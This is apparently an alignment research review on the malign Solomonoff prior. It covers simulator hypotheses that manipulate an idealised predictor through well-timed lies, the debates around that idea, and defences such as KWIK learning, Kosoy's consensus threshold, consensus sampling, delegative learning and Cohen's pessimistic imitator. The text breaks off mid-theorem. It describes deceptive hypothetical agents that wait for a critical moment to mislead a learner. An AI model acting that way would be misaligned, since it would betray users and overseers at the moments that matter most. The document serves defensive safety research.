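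The Solomonoff prior doesn't favor data that reach a predictor over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The ideal predictor is therefore surprised to be running inside a robot. It shouldn't be, because anything that makes inferences about our universe is also part of it. A hypothesis about simulators removes the surprise, since they would bother to simulate only decision makers. Wyeth compares this to a person arguing that they could so easily have been a rock that a thinking creator must have made them, and that they had better do what the creator wants.

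Wyeth and Kosoy thus find the error in much the same place. As in Christiano's argument, whether the error is large enough to matter depends on description lengths that nobody has measured, and Wyeth isn't sure which side they support.

He also lists obstacles for the attackers. Life has to evolve in their universe, because writing intelligence into the program would take more bits than pointing to the real predictor. It probably has to evolve early, since very late times can take many bits to specify. The inhabitants have to care deeply about universes they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with other groups of simulators that they cannot easily model.

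Experience should also make the predictor less concerned about simulators. Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post of Wyeth's, had argued that it would not, because simulators can stop each simulation after intervening and start a new one from a world that has seen no intervention. A lack of past interventions would then never count against the hypothesis. Wyeth answers that such a hypothesis must also specify when the intervention will come, and few moments have short descriptions. Among the first million time steps, for example, only about one in a thousand can have a description shorter than ten bits. The predictor should therefore expect interventions less and less often. But this happens very slowly, and Wyeth allows that the possibility of intervention could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important decisions. His overall guess is that the prior "probably isn't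 malign" in practice.

Wyeth's error and Matolcsi's problem can both be real. A predictor that expected from the start to be a physical machine would avoid the error, because it would not be surprised to find itself in a robot. But it would still have to count its simulated copies, and Taylor's aliens exploit this counting.

### Can anyone inside a program consult the prior?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and Christiano's agents live inside a program. Any universe they can simulate is therefore computable too, so the people in it can use only some computable substitute for the prior.

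According to nostalgebraist, this undermines the argument, because the agents can influence the true prior but cannot foresee how anyone would use it. They can foresee how people would use a substitute, but they may have no influence over it, since a predictor built for practical use would probably resemble a speed prior and give the agents' slow program almost no weight.

Self-simulation makes this worse. To see how a predictor treats their own program, the agents must simulate a world containing a predictor that runs it. Each level runs more slowly than the one that contains it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment is long past for the agents, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

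One reply was that the agents can reason about a predictor without simulating it in full. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust one adviser over another without building a copy of the government. Another reply was that theorists routinely study an ideal case and then correct for its differences from real cases.

nostalgebraist answered that some idealizations give wrong results however small the neglected effect is. Theories of airflow that leave out the thin boundary layer around a wing get the large-scale behaviour wrong. In this case the approximate predictor contains agents who use a rougher approximation, which contains agents who use a rougher one still, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. A defender pointed out that chess programs also have to think about opponents who are thinking about them, and that they play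 well even if they treat the deeper moves as random.

Part of the dispute concerned reflective oracles, which are mathematical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle. When a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer is a random one. A skeptic suspected that any message sent through the prior would be reduced to random noise for the same reason. The defender replied that if only two out of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with being predicted, the oracle has still supplied 99 bits of information. They agreed that somebody needed to write down a formal model, which neither of them had.

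One could also make the predictor computable. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which preserves an error bound of the usual form. That bound still permits a well-timed lie, so computability alone does not make a predictor safe. As with a speed prior, the programs that remain are the fast ones that predict well, and another commenter feared that one of these could be a learning program with goals of its own.

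Matolcsi considers the question "basically irrelevant". The simulators could live in a universe much like ours and just run more simulations, and the Oracle only needs reasonable guesses about what exists elsewhere.

The objection seems to undermine the literal version of Christiano's story, in which agents compute exactly what a Solomonoff predictor will see. It is weaker against Matolcsi's version, in which both sides rely on general reasoning. It gives people who build fast, practical predictors some reason to worry less, unless the predictor can think about simulators itself.

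### A policy of not paying

Later in the same discussion, nostalgebraist pointed out that if everyone lives in some program and is trying to work out which one, then would-be manipulators are possible victims too. Manipulation uses resources and makes beliefs less reliable for everyone who reasons this way, so agents who think alike might all decide against it. The opposing commenter largely agreed, but thought that naive agents might still exist and be worth attacking.

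A target can use the same reasoning. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed that an agent should refuse to do what simulators want, because they will simulate it only if they expect it to comply. The agent's observations fit equally well with being in the real world and with being in a simulation made to influence it. If its policy is to ignore simulators, the probability that it is in such a simulation falls to zero. A government that never pays ransoms hopes to discourage kidnappers in the same way.

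In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests a similar policy for people. Kosoy uses the name metacosmology for a hypothetical field that would study which simple laws produce intelligent life, what such life tends to want and what resources it has. Knowing the results could be dangerous, because anyone who can work out what simulators want can also be threatened by them. Kosoy says we would need to commit in advance not to give in to their blackmail.

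The main objection to refusal is that an agent cannot use a decision theory to choose an action without a model of its situation, and that model comes from its prior. If the prior is malign, the malign hypotheses are the agent's beliefs about the world. Its model might suddenly predict that almost every action leads to disaster, with no sign that simulators are behind the prediction. An agent that ignored such predictions would also ignore warnings of real disasters. If it suspected that it was being manipulated through its beliefs, that suspicion would also come from the prior.

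This objection seems decisive when the hypotheses are opaque programs and the agent sees only their forecasts. It is less convincing for a reasoner like Matolcsi's Oracle, which thinks explicitly about simulators and could notice that their plan depends on its response. But only an agent that has goals and chooses actions can adopt a policy of refusal, and the Oracle just reports what it expects.

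Christiano made a point similar to Kosoy's in the discussion of Xu's post. He thought that ruling out malign hypotheses would probably require an agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on what it values, and uses induction only to estimate those effects. He expected the vulnerability to return if the agent gets its values by predicting its own experiences, for instance by learning them from a human.

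Refusal also deters only simulators who can recognize a refuser. Suppose one target in a thousand gives in, and each one who does gains the simulator a million times the resources used by one simulation. Simulators who can't tell the targets apart would still gain far more than they use by simulating all of them, so a committed refuser would often be in a simulation. Its policy would protect the real world from its mistakes, but its simulated copies might suffer the threatened punishment. Threats may also stay believable for longer than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the threat was empty.

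Matolcsi would gladly make deals with simulators if humanity got a fair share, so he would not want a complete refusal. He objects to the Oracle giving up everything for one favourable observation.

### An atheist prior

Kosoy also suggests that designers might use metacosmology to build an "atheist prior", which excludes simulation hypotheses from the start, so the agent would not need to refuse them. Kosoy warns that this "might be very difficult in practice" and does not describe how to do it.

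Malign hypotheses are hard to filter out partly because the text of a 16-byte program doesn't show that a civilization will evolve when the program runs, or that this civilization will take an interest in predictors. A filter that looked for explicit simulations would also miss the kind of hypothesis that worried Taylor, which only reasons about what aliens would do.

An atheist prior would also prevent an agent in a simulation from learning that it was in one. In the exchange with Christiano, Kosoy imagined evidence that people would accept too, such as a discovery that the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, has the value that simulators like to use. An AI with that evidence would be right to think about simulators, but an atheist prior would prevent it from doing so.

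### Dr Nefarious

In a comment on abramdemski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Wentworth described a case in which the manipulator is real and the model is right about him. Dr Nefarious lives in the same world as the predictor's users and wants to influence anyone who models him. The users ask the predictor what he will do. If the answer depends on his choices, he can make them with the users' reaction in mind and so influence the users through an accurate forecast. If the answer does not depend on his choices, the users learn nothing about him from it. The users can avoid this problem only by not asking, but they may need to know what he will do to make good decisions.

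An atheist prior does not help here, since Dr Nefarious is not a simulator and the hypothesis that he exists is true. A policy of never rewarding him might give him less reason to try, but the users would have to adopt it and recognize which of their actions reward him.

In Wentworth's second example, a manipulator in the real world cooperates with an agent inside one of the predictor's hypotheses. Without communicating, they reach a bargain by each working out what the other would do. The manipulator produces a particular string of bits, and the agent's hypothesis predicts it perfectly. If the string is 100 bits long, that hypothesis gains a factor of 2^100 over any rival that treated the bits as coin flips. In this case the extra data strengthen the malign hypothesis, and the agent uses its new influence to help the manipulator.

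Another participant suggested training an AI to avoid imagining dangerous adversaries, and doing this before it can imagine them in detail. People rarely fall under the control of villains they have made up, which seemed encouraging. A reply pointed out that people may be safe only because they cannot simulate anyone smarter than themselves.

Wentworth concluded that these cases are failures to specify what we want. Nobody can say what the ideal response to a question about Dr Nefarious would be, so even a perfect search for the best response would not help. He expected that a good enough specification would include a good prior, leaving only the problem of agents that exploit an imperfect search. abramdemski replied that the malign prior needs a solution however it is classified, and that the usual measures of average error are not suited to finding one.

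## Can a predictor stay safe by answering only when its hypotheses agree?

A malign hypothesis does no harm while it predicts the same thing as the true one. In the earlier example of agents who lie at step 1,001, the learner was 80 per cent confident in the lie because it averaged two hypotheses that had just begun to disagree. A consensus learner instead answers only when its most plausible hypotheses agree closely enough, and otherwise asks a person to decide. Malign hypotheses can then keep most of the weight without doing damage, as long as the true one is also among those the learner consults. The drawback is that the learner may have to ask an enormous number of questions.

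### Knowing what it knows

Learning theorists studied such learners for other reasons. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined one kind, the KWIK learner, in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each giving an output for every possible input, and the environment picks one as the truth. At each step the environment presents an input, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output or a noisy version of it.

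Each prediction must fall within a fixed margin of the true output. A single prediction outside the margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a fixed limit. The learner can say "I don't know" only a bounded number of times, and ideally the bound grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

A KWIK learner must make no mistakes, even when the environment chooses the truth and the inputs adversarially. Many guarantees in machine learning assume that future inputs will resemble the training data, so they don't protect against agents who wait for an unusual moment. Other guarantees allow adversarial inputs but tolerate a limited number of mistakes. The Solomonoff error bound is one of these, so it does not rule out a well-timed lie.

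If the set of hypotheses is finite and the outputs are free of noise, a simple method called the enumeration algorithm works. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the data so far. When they all give the same output for a new input, it predicts that output. When any two differ, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct output, and removes the hypotheses that were wrong, of which there must be at least one. The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so with H hypotheses the learner outputs "I don't know" at most H − 1 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

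Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorized what happened with each group of patrons might have to say it 1,024 times.

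The framework was meant for agents that explore. In another of the paper's examples, an agent looking for the cheapest route provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, because this encourages it to try the road. An agent that might do irreversible harm should instead treat its uncertainty as a reason to avoid the road and ask.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes KWIK learning as a starting point for inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of building a system that detects when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case and asks the user only then. The paper retells a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network seemed to do very well, but somebody then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all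 the American ones on cloudy days, and that the network had learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would have output "I don't know" at the first sunny picture of an American tank.

Taylor and colleagues preferred KWIK to the alternatives for reasons that also apply to malign hypotheses. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible answers, can guarantee that the set contains the right one 95 per cent of the time, but a single error may be too many. Most forms of active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about, assume that new data will look like the old. This assumption fails if the Soviets repaint their tanks after hearing about the classifier. *Reliable prediction*, a wiki page on predicting human answers, adds that a learner choosing its own questions tends to ask weird ones. A KWIK learner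 avoids this because it asks only about cases that come up.

They also acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones, and that the guarantees require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. A variant called agnostic KWIK learning handles some cases in which no hypothesis is exactly right, but the number of questions may grow exponentially even for linear rules.

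### A question for every decision

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which the enumeration bound is ruinous, though it looks harmless for 90 hypotheses. A learner has N hypotheses about a person, one true and the rest bad, and it faces N risky decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses support the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one bad hypothesis disagrees with the true one. The learner does not know which decision is the dangerous one.

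With four hypotheses, the case might run like this:

| Decision | True | A | B | C | Hypotheses the answer removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | harmful | safe | safe | A |
| 2 | safe | safe | harmful | safe | B |
| 3 | safe | harmful | harmful | harmful | C |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | harmful | none left to remove |

The learner can observe only that one hypothesis disagrees with the other three, not the labels "safe" and "harmful". The odd one out is wrong on decision 1 but would have been right on decision 3. Since each hypothesis is the odd one out exactly once, the pattern of votes does not show which one to trust. The learner has to query every time there is a disagreement, and in the worst case each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. Christiano counted N queries. Cohen replied that the situation is not quite symmetrical, because some bad hypotheses have already been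 eliminated by the middle of the sequence, but he agreed with the conclusion. The learner is certain to finish after N − 1 queries, which is the same as the enumeration bound.

If all N hypotheses start with equal weight, the truth has a prior weight of 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to one over that weight. Bounds in learning theory are usually much smaller. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows that a learner that follows the majority of N deterministic hypotheses makes at most log₂ N errors, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, that is about 20 errors, compared with 999,999 questions. Christiano thought that the correct model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), which would make the difference far larger.

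In Christiano's case, a majority vote would do very well if judged by its number of mistakes. It would make only one, but on the one decision where an error is catastrophic. The logarithmic bound is on the number of mistakes, and a learner that may not make any has to ask questions instead.

The same problem appears in ordinary learning theory, without malign agents. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers rules that say "yes" to exactly one string of n bits and "no" to everything else. A learner that says "no" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals the string, but a learner that must never make a mistake may have to say "I don't know" 2^n − 1 times.

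They show that allowing even a few mistakes greatly reduces how often the predictor must abstain. If k mistakes are allowed, (k + 1) × H^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough for any set of H hypotheses. With a million hypotheses and three allowed mistakes, that is about 126 abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for this trade-off that also covers infinite sets. Allowing a few mistakes would suit most applications, but it is a poor choice against a malign hypothesis, because the agents need only one mistake and they choose when it happens.

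Cohen thought Christiano's case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. If a learner first sees a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else, and they will all be eliminated at once. While this continues, the number of questions is roughly logarithmic. Progress slows only when the remaining rivals can all predict correctly and choose when to err. Christiano had also said that a better result should exploit the fact that such hypotheses are weird and may be few. Kosoy's algorithm does this by assuming a limit on their combined weight.

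### Kosoy's threshold

The algorithm uses two numbers introduced earlier, the malign mass ε and the prior floor δ. Kosoy simplified the problem in three ways. There are only two possible actions, 0 and 1. Every hypothesis is deterministic, so it predicts one action, and a single wrong prediction eliminates it. The learner outputs the most likely action instead of drawing one at random.

Before starting, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each decision, it computes p₀, the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁, the total for those that predict 1. The learner does not rescale the weights as hypotheses drop out.

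- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it queries the user.

In the earlier example, the malign hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.08 and the true one 0.02. When they disagree, the malign hypothesis's false prediction leads by 0.06. If the designers set ε at 0.08 or more, this lead is too small and the learner asks.

Kosoy listed four safety assumptions:

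1. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the designers know δ.
2. All malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, and the designers know ε.
3. Any predictor that uses only part of the prior, with no malign hypotheses in it, is safe.
4. Replacing a prediction with a query never makes safe behavior unsafe.

To prove that the learner is safe, suppose it answers 0 because p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε. Removing all the malign hypotheses would lower p₀ by at most ε and could not raise p₁, so p₀ would still be greater than p₁. A predictor with no malign hypotheses would therefore also have answered 0. If the learner answers 0 because p₁ = 0, every surviving hypothesis predicts 0, including the true one. The argument for answering 1 is the same. So whenever the learner answers, it does what a predictor without malign hypotheses would have done, which is safe by assumption.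 Otherwise it asks, which is also safe by assumption.

To count the queries, let S be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses, p₀ + p₁. The learner asks only when the two sides' weights are within ε of each other, so the heavier side weighs at most (S + ε)/2. The user's answer eliminates one side, so at most (S + ε)/2 remains. While S is much larger than ε, each query roughly halves it, so about log₂(1/ε) queries bring S down to around ε.

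Once S is below ε, the halving argument no longer helps. Neither side can then lead by more than ε, so the learner answers only when all the surviving hypotheses agree, as in the enumeration algorithm. Each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis. Each hypothesis has weight at least δ, so at most about ε/δ of them remain, and the total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the surviving weight is at most 0.0102 after 13 queries. That leaves room for 101 hypotheses, so at most 100 more queries can follow, for a total of 113. Plain enumeration doesn't use ε, and with the same floor δ it could start with 10,000 hypotheses and make 9,999 queries.

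The formula also explains Christiano's case, where every hypothesis but one is bad and all have equal weight. The ratio of malign weight to true weight, ε/δ, is then N − 1, so the threshold doesn't help. Kosoy's algorithm works well only when this ratio is small.

### Testing the assumptions

Kosoy conceded that finding ε and δ "is not easy", but expected any safety scheme to depend on some numbers of this kind. Setting ε too high or δ too low only makes the learner ask more often than it needs to. If ε is too low, malign hypotheses may win a vote by more than the threshold. If δ is too high, the learner discards the true hypothesis before it starts, and the remaining hypotheses may then agree on a false answer without triggering a query. There is a separate dispute over how large the ratio ε/δ might be.

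The prior floor is also a stronger form of realizability, since the true hypothesis must have a weight above a threshold set in advance. In the enumeration algorithm, eliminating every hypothesis at least shows that the truth was never on the list. But this can happen only after a query, and the learner doesn't query when its wrong hypotheses agree.

Kosoy wanted a formal justification for the assumption that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, even though it sounds like the mildest of the four. Kosoy had explained earlier in the thread that it isn't enough to assume each hypothesis is harmless on its own, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from some harmless hypothesis.

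A boiler that bursts only if all three of its valves are closed shows how this can happen. The learner is imitating an operator who works from a checklist, and it has three equally weighted hypotheses about the checklist. In one the operator closes valves 1 and 2, in another valves 1 and 3, and in the third valves 2 and 3. For each valve, closing it has two thirds of the weight, a lead of one third. That is far above an ε of 0.01, so the learner closes all three valves without asking anyone. None of the hypotheses is malign, and the true one may well be among them. Hypotheses in which the operator checks the other valves before closing the last one would prevent the accident if they had enough weight, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that they do.

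Kosoy's assumption concerns the predictor as a whole, so it rules out such accidents only by assuming that they do not happen. As an alternative, Kosoy suggested assuming that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that a program would need a lot of extra information to produce it even if it could consult the demonstrator. A learner that mixes a few simple hypotheses about the demonstrator would then be unlikely to produce one by accident. The assumption would need careful wording, because "close every valve" is a dangerous strategy that a very short program can produce. Kosoy did not develop the idea further in the thread.

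Kosoy said that the assumption about querying "can and should be questioned". It clearly fails in some settings, such as when a car hands control to its driver in the middle of a skid, and the results could be worse if many systems stop to ask at the same time.

Kosoy also pointed to two dangers that the proof does not cover. First, the learner checks its hypotheses only when the user acts. A user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. Second, a malign hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of the computation that runs it, without ever making a false prediction. The best defense Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

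### People who do not always do the same thing

Real demonstrators are not deterministic. If a person sometimes turns left and sometimes right, hypotheses have to assign probabilities, and one observation rarely eliminates any of them. Kosoy thought extending the algorithm to this case was mostly a technical matter. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators, and guessed that random demonstrators would require about (ε/δ)². In the example above, 100 queries would become 10,000.

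The square is plausible because a malign hypothesis no longer has to make a plainly false prediction. It can shift a probability slightly, say by raising the chance of a harmful action from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and small shifts take a lot of data to detect. Li and colleagues give the standard calculation for a biased coin. By their bound, estimating the chance of heads to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 tosses, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

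Cohen was less sure that the extension would be routine. When every probability is 0 or 1, a sequence of them that tends to zero must eventually be exactly zero, so its sum is finite. Other probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. A proof that errors or queries become rare would therefore not show that their total is finite. Cohen raised this as a general worry and did not claim that it defeats the algorithm. One way to handle random demonstrators with a proof is to use a pessimistic imitator, which deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

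Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to a collection of generative models, some of which may be malicious. Their method has no prior. It assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, without knowing which, and it works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
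3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again, and give up after R attempts.

Suppose there are two safe models and one malicious one. The malicious model produces a harmful output half the time, and each safe model produces it once in a million times. The method will often draw the harmful output but nearly always reject it, because the two safe models assign it such a low probability. The chance of accepting it is one in a million on any one attempt, and so at most one in 100,000 over 10 attempts. In general, with R attempts, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of harm.

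The guarantee is attractive because it needs neither ε nor δ. However, the method requires a short list of models that includes enough safe ones, which the Solomonoff prior does not provide. It also abstains too often to be useful unless the safe models assign similar probabilities to the same outputs, and Kalai and colleagues report that even benign language models may overlap very little. Their bound applies to one prompt at a time and does not cover harm that builds up over several interactions.

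### Deferring with rewards

A consensus learner can also pursue rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) identifies traps as the difficulty, meaning states an agent can enter but never recover from. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 every time, while taking action b even once means a reward of 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so no algorithm can do well in both.

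Kosoy gives the agent the extra option of letting an advisor act in its place and watching what happens. The advisor does not have to be very good, but it must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and how the advisor behaves in it, and the advisor must be sane under every hypothesis.

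The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and starts following the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis assigns some probability to the advisor taking that action. If even one assigns zero, the agent delegates to the advisor. So as long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might really take, and none of those leads into a trap.

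Delegating to the advisor deals with both ways in which a malign hypothesis can mislead a reward-seeking agent. Suppose the malign hypothesis predicts a huge reward for a disastrous act. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor would never take that act, so the agent delegates, and the advisor does something else. Under the malign hypothesis, the act is the best one available, so the advisor should take it at least occasionally. The malign hypothesis therefore loses weight each time the advisor doesn't. Suppose instead that the malign hypothesis falsely predicts that a good action is a trap. The agent delegates again, and the advisor eventually takes the good action, which is impossible under the malign hypothesis.

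The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could block an action forever. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis, at most the threshold times the number of other hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.0001, the risk is at most about 1 per cent.

With suitable settings, making the agent's planning horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on total lost reward by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by about 10, so the agent loses less per step on average and relies on its advisor less often. The bound on delegations grows faster than the number of hypotheses, N, whereas Christiano wanted it to grow with the logarithm of N. The agent starts out lacking only ln N units of information, and every delegation provides at least some minimum amount. But that minimum is proportional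 to the threshold, which has to be below 1/N or the agent would discard every hypothesis at the start, so the minimum shrinks as N grows.

The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designers must choose the settings for a particular horizon. Cohen asked whether the agent's chance of falling into a trap would have any limit if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. Kosoy said it would not, because the paper assumes that the advisor's chance is exactly zero, but thought the result would extend easily to an advisor whose unsafe actions are much rarer than the best ones. Kosoy's agent needs stronger assumptions than an imitator because it is supposed to do nearly as well as possible, even if its advisor does not.

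Later work replaces the list of hypotheses with a notion of similarity. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that if a mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one, so the agent can ask when it is far from anything familiar. They prove that under this assumption alone, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking both go to zero over time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that seek rewards in worlds with infinitely many states. Their agent learns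 only to match its mentor, while Kosoy's can do better than its advisor.

These theorems do not apply to a learner that considers every program. A class of programs is learnable only if it is limited enough that past answers constrain future ones, but for any finite set of situations and any choice of answers, some program gives those answers. The assumption about similar situations also excludes much of what makes malign hypotheses dangerous, because the agents in them would prefer to lie in a situation that looks just like all the others.

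## How does a pessimistic imitator limit what a wrong model can do?

People do not always act the same way in the same situation, and they often cannot restart the world after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed for these conditions. It considers many models of its demonstrator, each assigning a probability to every possible action. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead. A wrong model can make the imitator ask more often, but as long as the true model is among the plausible ones, it cannot make the imitator more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen announced the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way to limit what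 agents inside a learner's models could accomplish.

Earlier theory about imitation covered only settings that restart, as when a learner driver gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a setting that doesn't restart, in which a sales representative emails potential clients. The representative can't start a relationship with a client over again, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients might want. The paper's imitator therefore has no separate training phase. It starts out ignorant and learns from the demonstrator while it works.

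### From models to actions

At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It weighs its models. Each starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator's own actions carry no information about the demonstrator, so they leave the weights unchanged.
2. It picks a top set. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. At most 1/α models can pass.
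3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the remaining probability it queries the demonstrator.

Suppose there are three models and two actions, A and B.

| Model | Weight | Share of the weight down to its rank | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
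| Second | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.05, all three models pass. The lowest probability is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so the imitator takes B on its own 10 per cent of the time and queries the other 90 per cent. With α = 0.2, the third model is excluded. The lowest probabilities are then 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so the imitator queries only 10 per cent of the time.

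If the first model is true and the third is malign, the only drawback of the larger top set is some extra queries. The third model gives B a probability of 1, but the imitator still takes B without querying only 10 per cent of the time, because that is the probability the first model gives it. The first time the demonstrator answers a query with A, the third model's weight falls to zero.

If the third model is the true one, the demonstrator always takes B, perhaps because A would be a disaster. With α = 0.05, the imitator never takes A. If the same situation keeps coming up, three answers of B remove the other two models from the top set, and the imitator stops querying. With α = 0.2, the imitator takes A 80 per cent of the time. It learns only from queries, so it takes A an average of eight times before its first query. One answer would then raise the third model's weight to 45 per cent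 and bring it back into the top set, but that would be too late if A is irreversible.

Unlike Kosoy's threshold algorithm, this method needs no estimate of the malign mass. It is closer to the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues. If their method assumes just one safe model and makes a single attempt, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it.

### Keeping the true model in the set

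In the results below, w is the true model's prior weight, m is the number of possible actions, and θ is the probability of a query at a given step.

This limit depends on the true model staying in the top set. By Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues, it stays there forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If the third model in the example had started with a prior weight of 0.1, an α of 0.05 would guarantee a probability of only 50 per cent, and the designers would need an α of 0.001 to guarantee 99 per cent.

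The proof tracks one divided by the true model's weight. When the demonstrator acts, this quantity may go up or down, but on average it does not rise. Like the fortune of a gambler in a game with no expected profit, it has a probability of at most 1/c of ever growing by a factor of c. It starts at 1/w, and the true model can leave the top set only if the quantity reaches 1/α. This requires growth by a factor of w/α, so the probability that the true model ever leaves is at most α/w.

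### How much it asks

Theorem 1 limits the queries. Summed over all time, the expected value of θ³ is at most

s = m × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The number of queries can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would make around 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and would never stop querying. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), so the fraction of steps with a query goes to zero.

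The proof begins with an easier problem, in which a learner observes every symbol of a sequence. The learner ranks its models by weight and averages the forecasts of the top n. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of this average's squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3. Averaging over all the models would give a bound that grows only with log(1/w). The bound grows with 1/w when the learner ignores all but the top few models, as it does when the learner follows only the MAP hypothesis, the single most probable one.

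One can recover the nth model's forecast from two of these averages, one that includes the model and one that stops just before it. If the model makes up at least a fraction α of the first average, its errors can be at most about 1/α times as large as those of the averages, which multiplies the bound on the squared errors by 1/α². The top set has at most 1/α members, so summing over them gives a bound of (24/w + 12)/α³.

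When every top model is close to the truth, the lowest probabilities are too, so little probability is left over for queries. If the imitator always saw the demonstrator act, this argument would limit the sum of θ². But it sees the demonstrator act only when it queries, so it can test a disagreement among its models only a fraction θ of the time. The argument therefore limits the sum of θ × θ², which is why the bound has a cube.

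### How closely events follow the demonstrator

While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, and the total shortfall is exactly θ. Theorem 3 follows almost immediately. Given that the true model never leaves the top set, the expected sum over time of the cubed total gap between the imitator's and demonstrator's probabilities is at most s/(1 − α/w), so the imitator converges to the demonstrator.

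Theorem 4 compares whole histories. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average amount of evidence an observer would gather that the imitator had been acting and not the demonstrator. Over t steps, again given that the true model stays in the set, this evidence is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

It grows more slowly than t, so the evidence per step goes to zero. The measure is usefully asymmetric. It penalizes an imitator heavily for causing events the demonstrator would not cause, but only lightly for failing to do something the demonstrator occasionally would.

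Theorem 5 concerns bad events directly. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let x = t²s/(27p). When the imitator runs instead, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays in the top set is at most

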